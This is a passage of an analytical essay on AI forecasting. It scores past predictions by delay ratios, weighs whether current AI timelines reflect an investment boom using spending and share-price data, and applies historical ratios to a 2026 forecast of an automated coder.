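| Who | When made | Forecast | Date given | Outcome | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey | End of 2024 | 2% of Americans name technology as the country's top problem | End of 2025 | About 0.6% | more than 1 |
| Altman | January 2025 | Agents materially change companies' output | 2025 | Little sign in profits | probably above 1 |
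| Programmers in METR's trial | Early 2025 | AI cuts task time by 24% | At once | Tasks took 19% longer | none, wrong direction |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | AI makes AI progress 1.7 times as fast | About April 2027 | About November 2026, at Anthropic | 0.8 |
| Amodei | May 2025 | Unemployment of 10% to 20% | 2026 to 2030 | Open | at least 1.6 for the earliest date |
| Greenblatt | For 2026 | AI progress 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast | 2026 | About 1.7 at Anthropic | probably below 1 |

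### Who erred in which direction

Forecasters did better on AI's capabilities than on its impact when they predicted both for the same year. In the AI Digest survey, their 80% ranges contained the answer 81% of the time for benchmarks, 73% for public concern and 58% for revenue. Epoch suggests that forecasters had less good data on real-world effects to extrapolate from. Benchmarks have published histories of scores, but nobody had a comparable series for the profits firms make from AI.

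The accurate capability forecasts looked one year ahead, while panels that looked five or more years ahead gave dates that were far too late, with ratios of 0.4 or less. Impact forecasts predicted effects too early for ordinary companies and public opinion, but too late for research inside AI companies, where the users build the tools and don't need persuading to adopt them.

Each dated capability forecast by Musk or Amodei that has come due predicted too early a date on at least one reasonable reading, while expert panels predicted too late a date in all four of theirs. Respondents to the AI Digest survey, who shared many of the company leaders' views, were close to right on average. The comparison favours the panels in one respect, because a panel publishes all its answers, whereas people remember a chief executive's boldest remarks. The same selective memory affects the record of Herbert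 Simon's forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s.

Anthropic expected AI to do most programming sooner than it did, yet planned for less revenue than it earned. A company that plans for too much revenue may buy computing power it can't pay for, while a chief executive who predicts a new AI ability too early risks little more than embarrassment.

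## Whether current AI timelines are boom-peak forecasts

An AI timeline is a boom-peak forecast if someone made it when expectations were near their highest and those expectations influenced its date. Most of the predicted dates haven't arrived, so the forecasts scored so far can't tell us whether current timelines fit this description. But we can use investment and share prices to check the first condition, and test the second by looking at how published dates moved when expectations changed.

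### Spending, borrowing and use

Sterling's *Bubble or Boom?* (2026) reports that four of the largest American technology companies planned to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and chips. That is about 80% more than the roughly $400 billion they spent in 2025. The Week's *The AI bubble* cites a Brookings Institution projection that AI infrastructure will cost $10 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.6% of American national income each year. Electrification, the highways and the internet each took a smaller share.

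A boom, as defined here, also requires investment to rise much faster than use, which is less clear for 2026. The Week reported that 25% of American businesses used AI in October 2026, up from 13% a year earlier, so adoption grew about as fast as the four companies' spending. If these figures come from the Census Bureau's survey, part of the rise may be due to its wider survey question. Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than either, to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly 14 times as much as a year earlier.

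The gap between investment and use is larger in dollars than in growth rates. Gartner (2026) calculates that owners of AI data centres need a total of $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12% return. If they keep spending at the current pace, they may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion. They are also relying more on debt. The Week reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta borrowed about $214 billion in 2026, up from $83 billion in 2025.

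Two of the warning signs that Goldfarb and Kirsch identified are present. Nobody knows how profitable AI models will be, and investors can now buy a "pure play" because Anthropic has sold shares to the public. Mint's *AI stocks look cheap, but skeptics say it’s a mirage* calls the offering the largest ever. On this evidence AI is in an investment boom, though customers are also spending a great deal.

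### Whether the boom has peaked

Share prices fell sharply in November 2026. Euronews' *Global stock rout deepens after worst US chip sell-off since 2020* (2026) linked the fall to fears about AI data centres. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell more than 11% from its early-October record but had recovered about half of that loss by 1 December, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026). Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, was still about 34% below its record.

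The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) attributes the fall in AI shares to a leadership crisis at Nvidia, strong Democratic gains in the midterm elections, and worries about circular financing, in which AI companies fund the customers who buy from them. None of these showed that AI models were less capable than people had thought, so a fall in share prices is weak evidence against a forecast of AI capability.

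Investors became more cautious about technology shares even as analysts became more hopeful. In a Bank of America survey, the percentage of fund managers holding more technology shares than their benchmark, minus the percentage holding fewer, fell from 37% to 12%, according to Business Insider Japan's *急落を経て株価が反発。「サンタクロース・ラリー」を先取りする投資家も*. Mint reports that after the end of September analysts raised their profit forecast for the chip designer AMD by 23%, while its shares fell by 31%, from 44 times expected profits to 25 times. That price looks cheap only if the forecasts are right, and in 2000 analysts were too optimistic about the companies they expected to grow fastest.

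The market had also recovered from several earlier falls. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) describes a slide in February and March, a return to records by May, further drops in June and July, and a worldwide fall in September after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development. Chip shares recovered from the September fall in about a week. By October, Wall Street was debating whether the latest warnings were "another head fake", according to Ma's *'How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?'* (2026).

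Any date given now for the peak of the AI boom is itself a forecast. AI share prices may have peaked in early October 2026, but spending had not, since Alphabet and Amazon had signalled that they would spend even more in 2027.

### Gartner's placements of AI

Gartner has published its own view of where AI stands every year, but the positions depend on which label it uses.

| Date | Technology | Position on the hype cycle |
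|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Generative AI | Peak |
| July 2024 | Generative AI for procurement | Peak |
| August 2024 | Generative AI | Past the peak |
| July 2025 | Generative AI for procurement | Trough |
| August 2025 | Multimodal AI, which handles images and sound as well as text | Peak |
| January 2026 | AI | Trough throughout 2026 |
| 2026 | Agentic AI | Peak |
| September 2026, Japan | Frontier AI and agentic AI | Peak |

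In the first of these placements, Gartner (2023) expected generative AI to bring transformational benefits in two to five years, so that forecast remains open until 2028. The forecast for procurement has probably failed. Gartner (2024) said generative AI would reach the plateau within two years, partly because 73% of procurement leaders had expected to adopt it by the end of 2024, but Gartner (2025) put it in the trough. If it was still in the trough in December 2026, the delay ratio was at least 1.2.

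Gartner's description of the trough no longer matches its 2003 guide, which said that fewer than 5% of potential users had adopted a technology at that stage. Gartner (2025) said that generative AI would be in the trough in 2026 even though its features were "now ubiquitous" in software that companies already owned. Gartner (2026) said that AI would stay in the trough all year and, in the same release, forecast that worldwide AI spending would rise 44% to $2.52 trillion.

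The 2003 guide also describes almost no adoption at the peak, but Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* places AI agents there with 17% of organisations already using them. More than 60% expected to do so within two years. Such plans are a poor basis for a forecast, as Forrester found when more than 90% of firms planned to trade on the internet. Gartner (2026) expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027.

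The Japanese chart, described in ITmedia's *Newオンプレミス、RAG、SREはもう“幻滅期* (2026), puts frontier AI, the most advanced models, at the peak. These are largely generative models, so the same systems were in the trough as "generative AI" and at the peak as "frontier AI".

These placements describe how corporate buyers feel about AI, not what AI researchers expect. Gartner's John-David Lovelock told CIO Dive that expectations for AI "won't get lower than they are this year", referring to 2026. Several forecasters shortened their timelines that year.

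### Peaks that people declared

In June 2020, Cross wrote in The Economist that enthusiasm for AI was stalling (*An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in*). A Gartner analyst said that AI might fall onto the downslope of the hype cycle that year. Cross was right about some of the period's boldest forecasts. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists a decade later, so the ratio of elapsed time to forecast time is at least 2.0 for the five-year forecast and at least 1.0 for the ten-year one.

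But Cross also wrote that chatbots had only a shallow appearance of understanding, which would limit how useful they could become. OpenAI had described GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT's first model, only weeks earlier. Five years later, about 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to Quagliotto in *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment*. Cross had allowed for another breakthrough but did not suggest that one had already begun.

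In August 2024, The Economist declared that AI was losing hype again. Share prices of leading Western AI companies had dropped by 15% in a month, and only 4.8% of American firms used AI, down from 5.4% earlier in the year. The Nasdaq was back at record highs before the end of the year, and the proportion of firms using AI had roughly doubled by August 2025.

The third occasion was the release of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users found it disappointing, Sam Altman said that investors as a whole were overexcited, and a report from MIT researchers claimed that 95% of organisations had got no return from generative AI. Technology shares fell for a few days, then rose to new records. METR had measured GPT-5's 50% time horizon at two hours and 17 minutes, close to the existing trend, so anyone who relied on the public reaction would have misjudged the direction of progress. By March 2026,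 the leading model's horizon was around 12 hours, with a wide margin of error.

None of the three marked a lasting high in AI's abilities or in spending on it, but the next warning could still be right. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned of "irrational exuberance" in December 1996, more than three years before the Nasdaq peaked. In October 2002 the index was lower than on the day he spoke. People who warn of a crash can also predict it too early, and investors who ignored Greenspan because prices had kept rising lost money when the market fell.

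### How the published dates moved

The table sets changes in several published medians beside the direction of American technology shares, a rough measure of the mood.

| Forecaster | Event | Earlier median | Later median | Technology shares in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, surveyed by AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 (in 2016) | 2059 (in mid-2022) | Rose, then fell |
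| AI researchers, surveyed by AI Impacts | The same | 2059 (in mid-2022) | 2047 (in late 2023) | Rose |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | The 2050s (in early 2022) | About 2040 (in mid-2022) | Fell |
| Metaculus | The same | About 2031 (at the end of 2024) | About 2033 (in late 2025) | Rose |
| Metaculus | The same | About 2033 (in late 2025) | October 2032 (in July 2026) | Fell, rose, then fell |
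| Kokotajlo | Artificial general intelligence | 2028 (in April 2025) | About 2030 (in late 2025) | Rose |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 (at the end of 2025) | Mid-2028 (in April 2026) | Fell |

AI Impacts is a research group that surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, and Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts. The AI Futures Project defines an automated coder as a system that could replace the entire programming staff of a leading AI company.

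If forecast dates simply followed the market, they would move closer when shares rose and further away when they fell. Only the second row clearly shows this pattern. Four rows show the opposite, and in the other two the date barely moved. The rows aren't independent, because forecasters read one another, but they make it hard to argue that AI timelines follow share prices.

Share prices may be the wrong measure of mood, though. Kokotajlo moved his date later in the months after GPT-5's poor reception, and earlier when AI programming tools impressed many engineers at the start of 2026. His dates fit the mood among people who follow AI closely much better than they fit the market. But new results also changed that mood, and a forecaster ought to respond to them.

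The shift in researchers' forecasts from 2059 to 2047 could likewise reflect either hype or real progress. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which drew a great deal of publicity, and GPT-4, which was much more capable. The Metaculus date is more informative because it dropped by more than a decade in the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, in response to a run of new models that most of the public had never heard of.

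### Definitions and reasons

Between the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament and its 2026 survey, the estimated chance of artificial general intelligence by 2050 fell slightly among AI specialists and rose among superforecasters. In 2022, specialists put it at about 46% and superforecasters at about 21%. In 2026, the median chance of arrival before 2100 was 80%. Assuming it arrived by then, the median arrival year was 2050 for specialists and 2047 for superforecasters. Halving the 80% implies that specialists saw a roughly 40% chance by 2050, and that superforecasters saw the same chance by 2047, almost twice their 2022 figure for 2050.

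Both comparisons are rough. The two panels had different members and used different definitions of general AI. The 2022 question depended on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would agree that general AI existed, and the later one required AI to outperform most top professionals in every job that isn't mainly physical. A more demanding definition leads to a later forecast date even if opinions haven't changed.

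The AI Impacts survey shows how much the wording of a question can change a forecast. In 2023 the researchers surveyed gave a median date of 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for machines that could do every occupation. The two dates should be close together because a job consists of tasks, but they are 69 years apart. A reader who compared the first figure from one year with the second from another could mistake the difference between the questions for a large change in opinion.

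The researchers' median forecast for human-level AI was 45 years away in 2016, 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Forecasters have therefore moved the date earlier instead of postponing it, contrary to the common sceptical claim that human-level AI is always twenty years away. This doesn't show that the date is right.

Kokotajlo's estimates don't look like a product of the boom either. According to the AI Futures Project, his median for general AI was about 2030 in late 2020, two years before ChatGPT. It moved to 2027 during the first years of the boom, perhaps because of the excitement, but was back at about 2030 by the end of 2025.

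Forecasters differ in how well they explain such changes. Medians from AI Impacts and Metaculus show that opinion moved but not why. The AI Futures Project publishes reasons with its dates. At the end of 2025 it moved them later, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before AI could do all the programming, it said. In April 2026 it moved them earlier, citing faster growth in METR's time horizons, which it thought were doubling every four to four and a half months. Readers can check both claims, and METR's later study of Anthropic suggests that the first revision went too far.

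### Reasons to push the dates back

The historical case for discounting current AI timelines is that forecasts from earlier booms mostly had ratios of about 1.5 to 4, and nobody at the time thought their own forecast was too optimistic. AI forecasts have a bad record going back to Simon's. The incentives also resemble those of earlier booms. Anthropic and OpenAI need enormous sums to train their models, and investors are more likely to provide the money if they expect a transformation soon.

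Many timelines also assume the boom will continue. Models of AI progress usually rely on growth in computing power, which depends on funding. Suppose that half of progress comes from more computing power and half from better methods, and that a crash halves the growth in computing power. Progress would then run at 75% of its former pace, and the remaining time would grow by a third, even if the forecaster was right about the technology.

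Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-developed argument for slow effects. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate new AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the adoption of those products, and argue that different factors limit the speed of each. Adoption requires organisations to change their routines and, in areas such as medicine, to have evidence that a system is safe before they rely on it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They expect the largest economic effects to take decades.

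Their argument is more about adoption and impact than capability, though they extend it to research. They think companies learn what a system can't do by using it in real work, so slow adoption also slows the next round of improvement. This view fits AI companies less well, because they use their own tools as soon as they develop them and see the failures themselves.

Brooks gives a more direct reason to doubt forecasts of capability. He argues that people who see a machine perform one task credit it with the general competence of a person who could do that task. For example, a machine that wins programming contests may not be able to maintain a large program, though a person who wins them probably could. The gap between benchmark scores and OpenAI's data on real research tasks supports his argument, but it doesn't show how quickly the gap will close.

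Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that language models fail on problems unlike those in their training data, and that making the models larger won't solve this. His timing has been poor. In March 2022, a year before GPT-4, he published an essay saying that deep learning was hitting a wall. But he has also put his view to a test. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average.

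### Reasons to leave them alone

The main difference from earlier AI booms is that researchers now measure progress. When Simon forecast in 1957 that a computer would become chess champion, he had no series of results to extend. Forecasters in 2026 can use benchmark scores, time horizons and controlled studies. The nearest comparison is computing, where a steady trend helped Kahn and Wiener's forecasts succeed about twice as often as their forecasts in other fields.

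A measured trend can still mislead people who stop checking the current rate, as telecommunications companies did in the late 1990s. METR can no longer measure the best AI models precisely, which makes the current rate harder to check.

The second reason is the record of this boom. Forecasts by expert panels, revenue forecasts and some estimates of research speed had ratios below 1, and even the company concerned underestimated its own revenue. Sceptics can reply that many of these forecasts came from people who were never caught up in the excitement. The 2022 tournament took place before the boom began, so its errors are weak evidence about forecasts made at a peak. That objection doesn't apply to the AI Digest survey, whose respondents were enthusiasts and still underestimated both progress on OSWorld and revenue.

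Some forecasters with short timelines also have nothing to sell. Cotra works for a non-profit organisation, and Kokotajlo gave up a job at OpenAI and risked losing his shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Metaculus users mostly compete for points. This weakens the argument from incentives, but forecasts may still be biased towards early dates because people who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to spend their careers forecasting it. AI Impacts avoids much of this problem by inviting authors from whole conferences to take its survey, and its median is far later than Kokotajlo's.

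The survey is therefore a stronger reason to discount current timelines than the incentives are. But the researchers surveyed have also underestimated progress. In 2022 they thought some tasks, such as writing simple programs from a description, were still several years off, but AI could do them within a year or so.

### One forecast under several ratios

In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder was mid-2028, about 27 months away. Multiplying the 27 months by a delay ratio and counting from April 2026 gives an adjusted date. A ratio of 1.33 gives 36 months, or April 2029, and a ratio of 2.5 gives 67.5 months, or late 2031.

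| Where the ratio comes from | Ratio | Date for the automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| AI research speed-up in *AI 2027* | 0.8 | Early 2028 |
| Forrester's online shopping forecasts after the crash | 1.0 | Mid-2028 |
| First paid driverless taxi service, median of four companies' forecasts | 1.15 | Late 2028 |
| *AI 2027*, graded in August 2026 | 1.33 | April 2029 |
| *AI 2027*, first grading | 1.5 | August 2029 |
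| Lux's nanotechnology revenue forecasts | 1.7 | Early 2030 |
| Online shopping forecasts at the peak of the internet boom | 2.0 | October 2030 |
| Driverless cars as the companies described them | More than 3 | After January 2033 |
| Simon's chess forecast | 4.0 | April 2035 |

The dates span more than seven years, so the choice of comparison affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. Even with the longest discount, the automated coder arrives within a decade of the forecast. A reader who fully accepts the historical record should expect the automated coder later than Kokotajlo does, but sooner than the typical AI researcher expects machines to do every task.

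Multiplying the median also assumes that the event will happen. If a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that nobody ever builds an automated coder, their overall median is the 56th percentile (50/90) of the forecast that assumes someone does, which is a little later than that forecast's median. If the chance is 30%, the share of Gartner's technologies that enter the trough and stay there, it is the 71st percentile (50/70). Timelines usually have a long tail of late dates, so this could add many years.

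### Correcting a forecast twice

The table can mislead because the ratios of 1.33 and 1.5 measure the error in one forecast, and Kokotajlo has since made another. They come from grading *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. *AI 2027* placed a superhuman coder, a similar though not identical system, in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At a ratio of 1.5, it would arrive in February 2028.

By April 2026 Kokotajlo had seen the first grading and was forecasting mid-2028. That date is 39 months after the scenario's publication, 1.7 times the span of the original forecast. Multiplying the time remaining in the new forecast by 1.33 raises that ratio to 2.1, and multiplying it by 2.5 raises it to about 3.5. Either correction counts the slow progress of 2025 twice, because Kokotajlo's revision already reflects it.

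Discounting a revised forecast requires evidence that revised forecasts also tend to be too early. The online shopping forecasts show that this depends on why the forecaster revised. Forrester's revisions during the boom made its forecasts worse, while its forecast after the crash needed no correction for growth. Kokotajlo's revision at the end of 2025 resembles Forrester's after the crash. His April 2026 revision moved the date earlier again while investment was still rising, so it could be either kind, and that uncertainty is the main reason to apply some discount.

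The correction should also start from the newest forecast, because applying a ratio to the April date ignores the new evidence the AI Futures Project had by late 2026. That evidence included METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed.

### Ratios for adoption and ratios for capability

Online shopping reached its forecast level only when millions of households had changed how they shopped. An automated coder could exist without anyone outside an AI company changing anything, so online shopping's ratio of actual to forecast time includes delays that don't apply. This difference matters a lot for driverless cars, where the ratio is far lower for the first service than for wide use.

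For forecasts of capability alone, the ratios run from 0.2 for the mathematics olympiad to 4 for chess, which is too wide a range to give a single correction. The ratios do suggest that slow adoption by customers is less of a concern than whether the measured skills are the ones the job requires.

Building an automated coder also depends on more than capability. To replace a company's whole programming staff, a system would need to work reliably with old software, unclear instructions and colleagues who change their minds. OpenAI's data on its own agents suggest they can't yet do this. Some of the obstacles that delayed online trade between businesses could therefore also slow automation inside the AI companies. These companies should overcome them faster, because they have a lot to gain and employ people who can do it.

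Forecasts of AI's effect on employment or economic growth depend on adoption by ordinary firms, so the ratios from the internet boom suit them better. A reader could reasonably leave Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder almost unchanged but double the time he allows for its effects on the rest of the economy.

### Delays that people choose

A forecast can also turn out too early because people decide to slow down. Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Investing News Network reports that other heads of AI companies agreed. In August, OpenAI had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks.

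Suppose the automated coder was on course to arrive exactly on Kokotajlo's date, but the leading companies stopped all relevant work for six months. It would arrive after 33 months instead of 27, a ratio of 1.2. Someone who saw only the ratio might conclude that the boom had made him too optimistic, even though he had judged the technology perfectly. We should subtract the six months when scoring his view of the technology, but not when scoring the date itself, which is what a government or an investor needs.

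The subtraction is difficult in practice because a pause in training one model leaves researchers free to work on others, so a two-week pause may delay progress by less than two weeks. Companies may also announce a pause when a model has disappointed them. The AI Impacts survey avoids part of the problem by asking researchers to assume that scientific work continues without major disruption. Its dates are therefore forecasts of what would happen without a long pause, and they could not be scored as ordinary predictions if one occurred.
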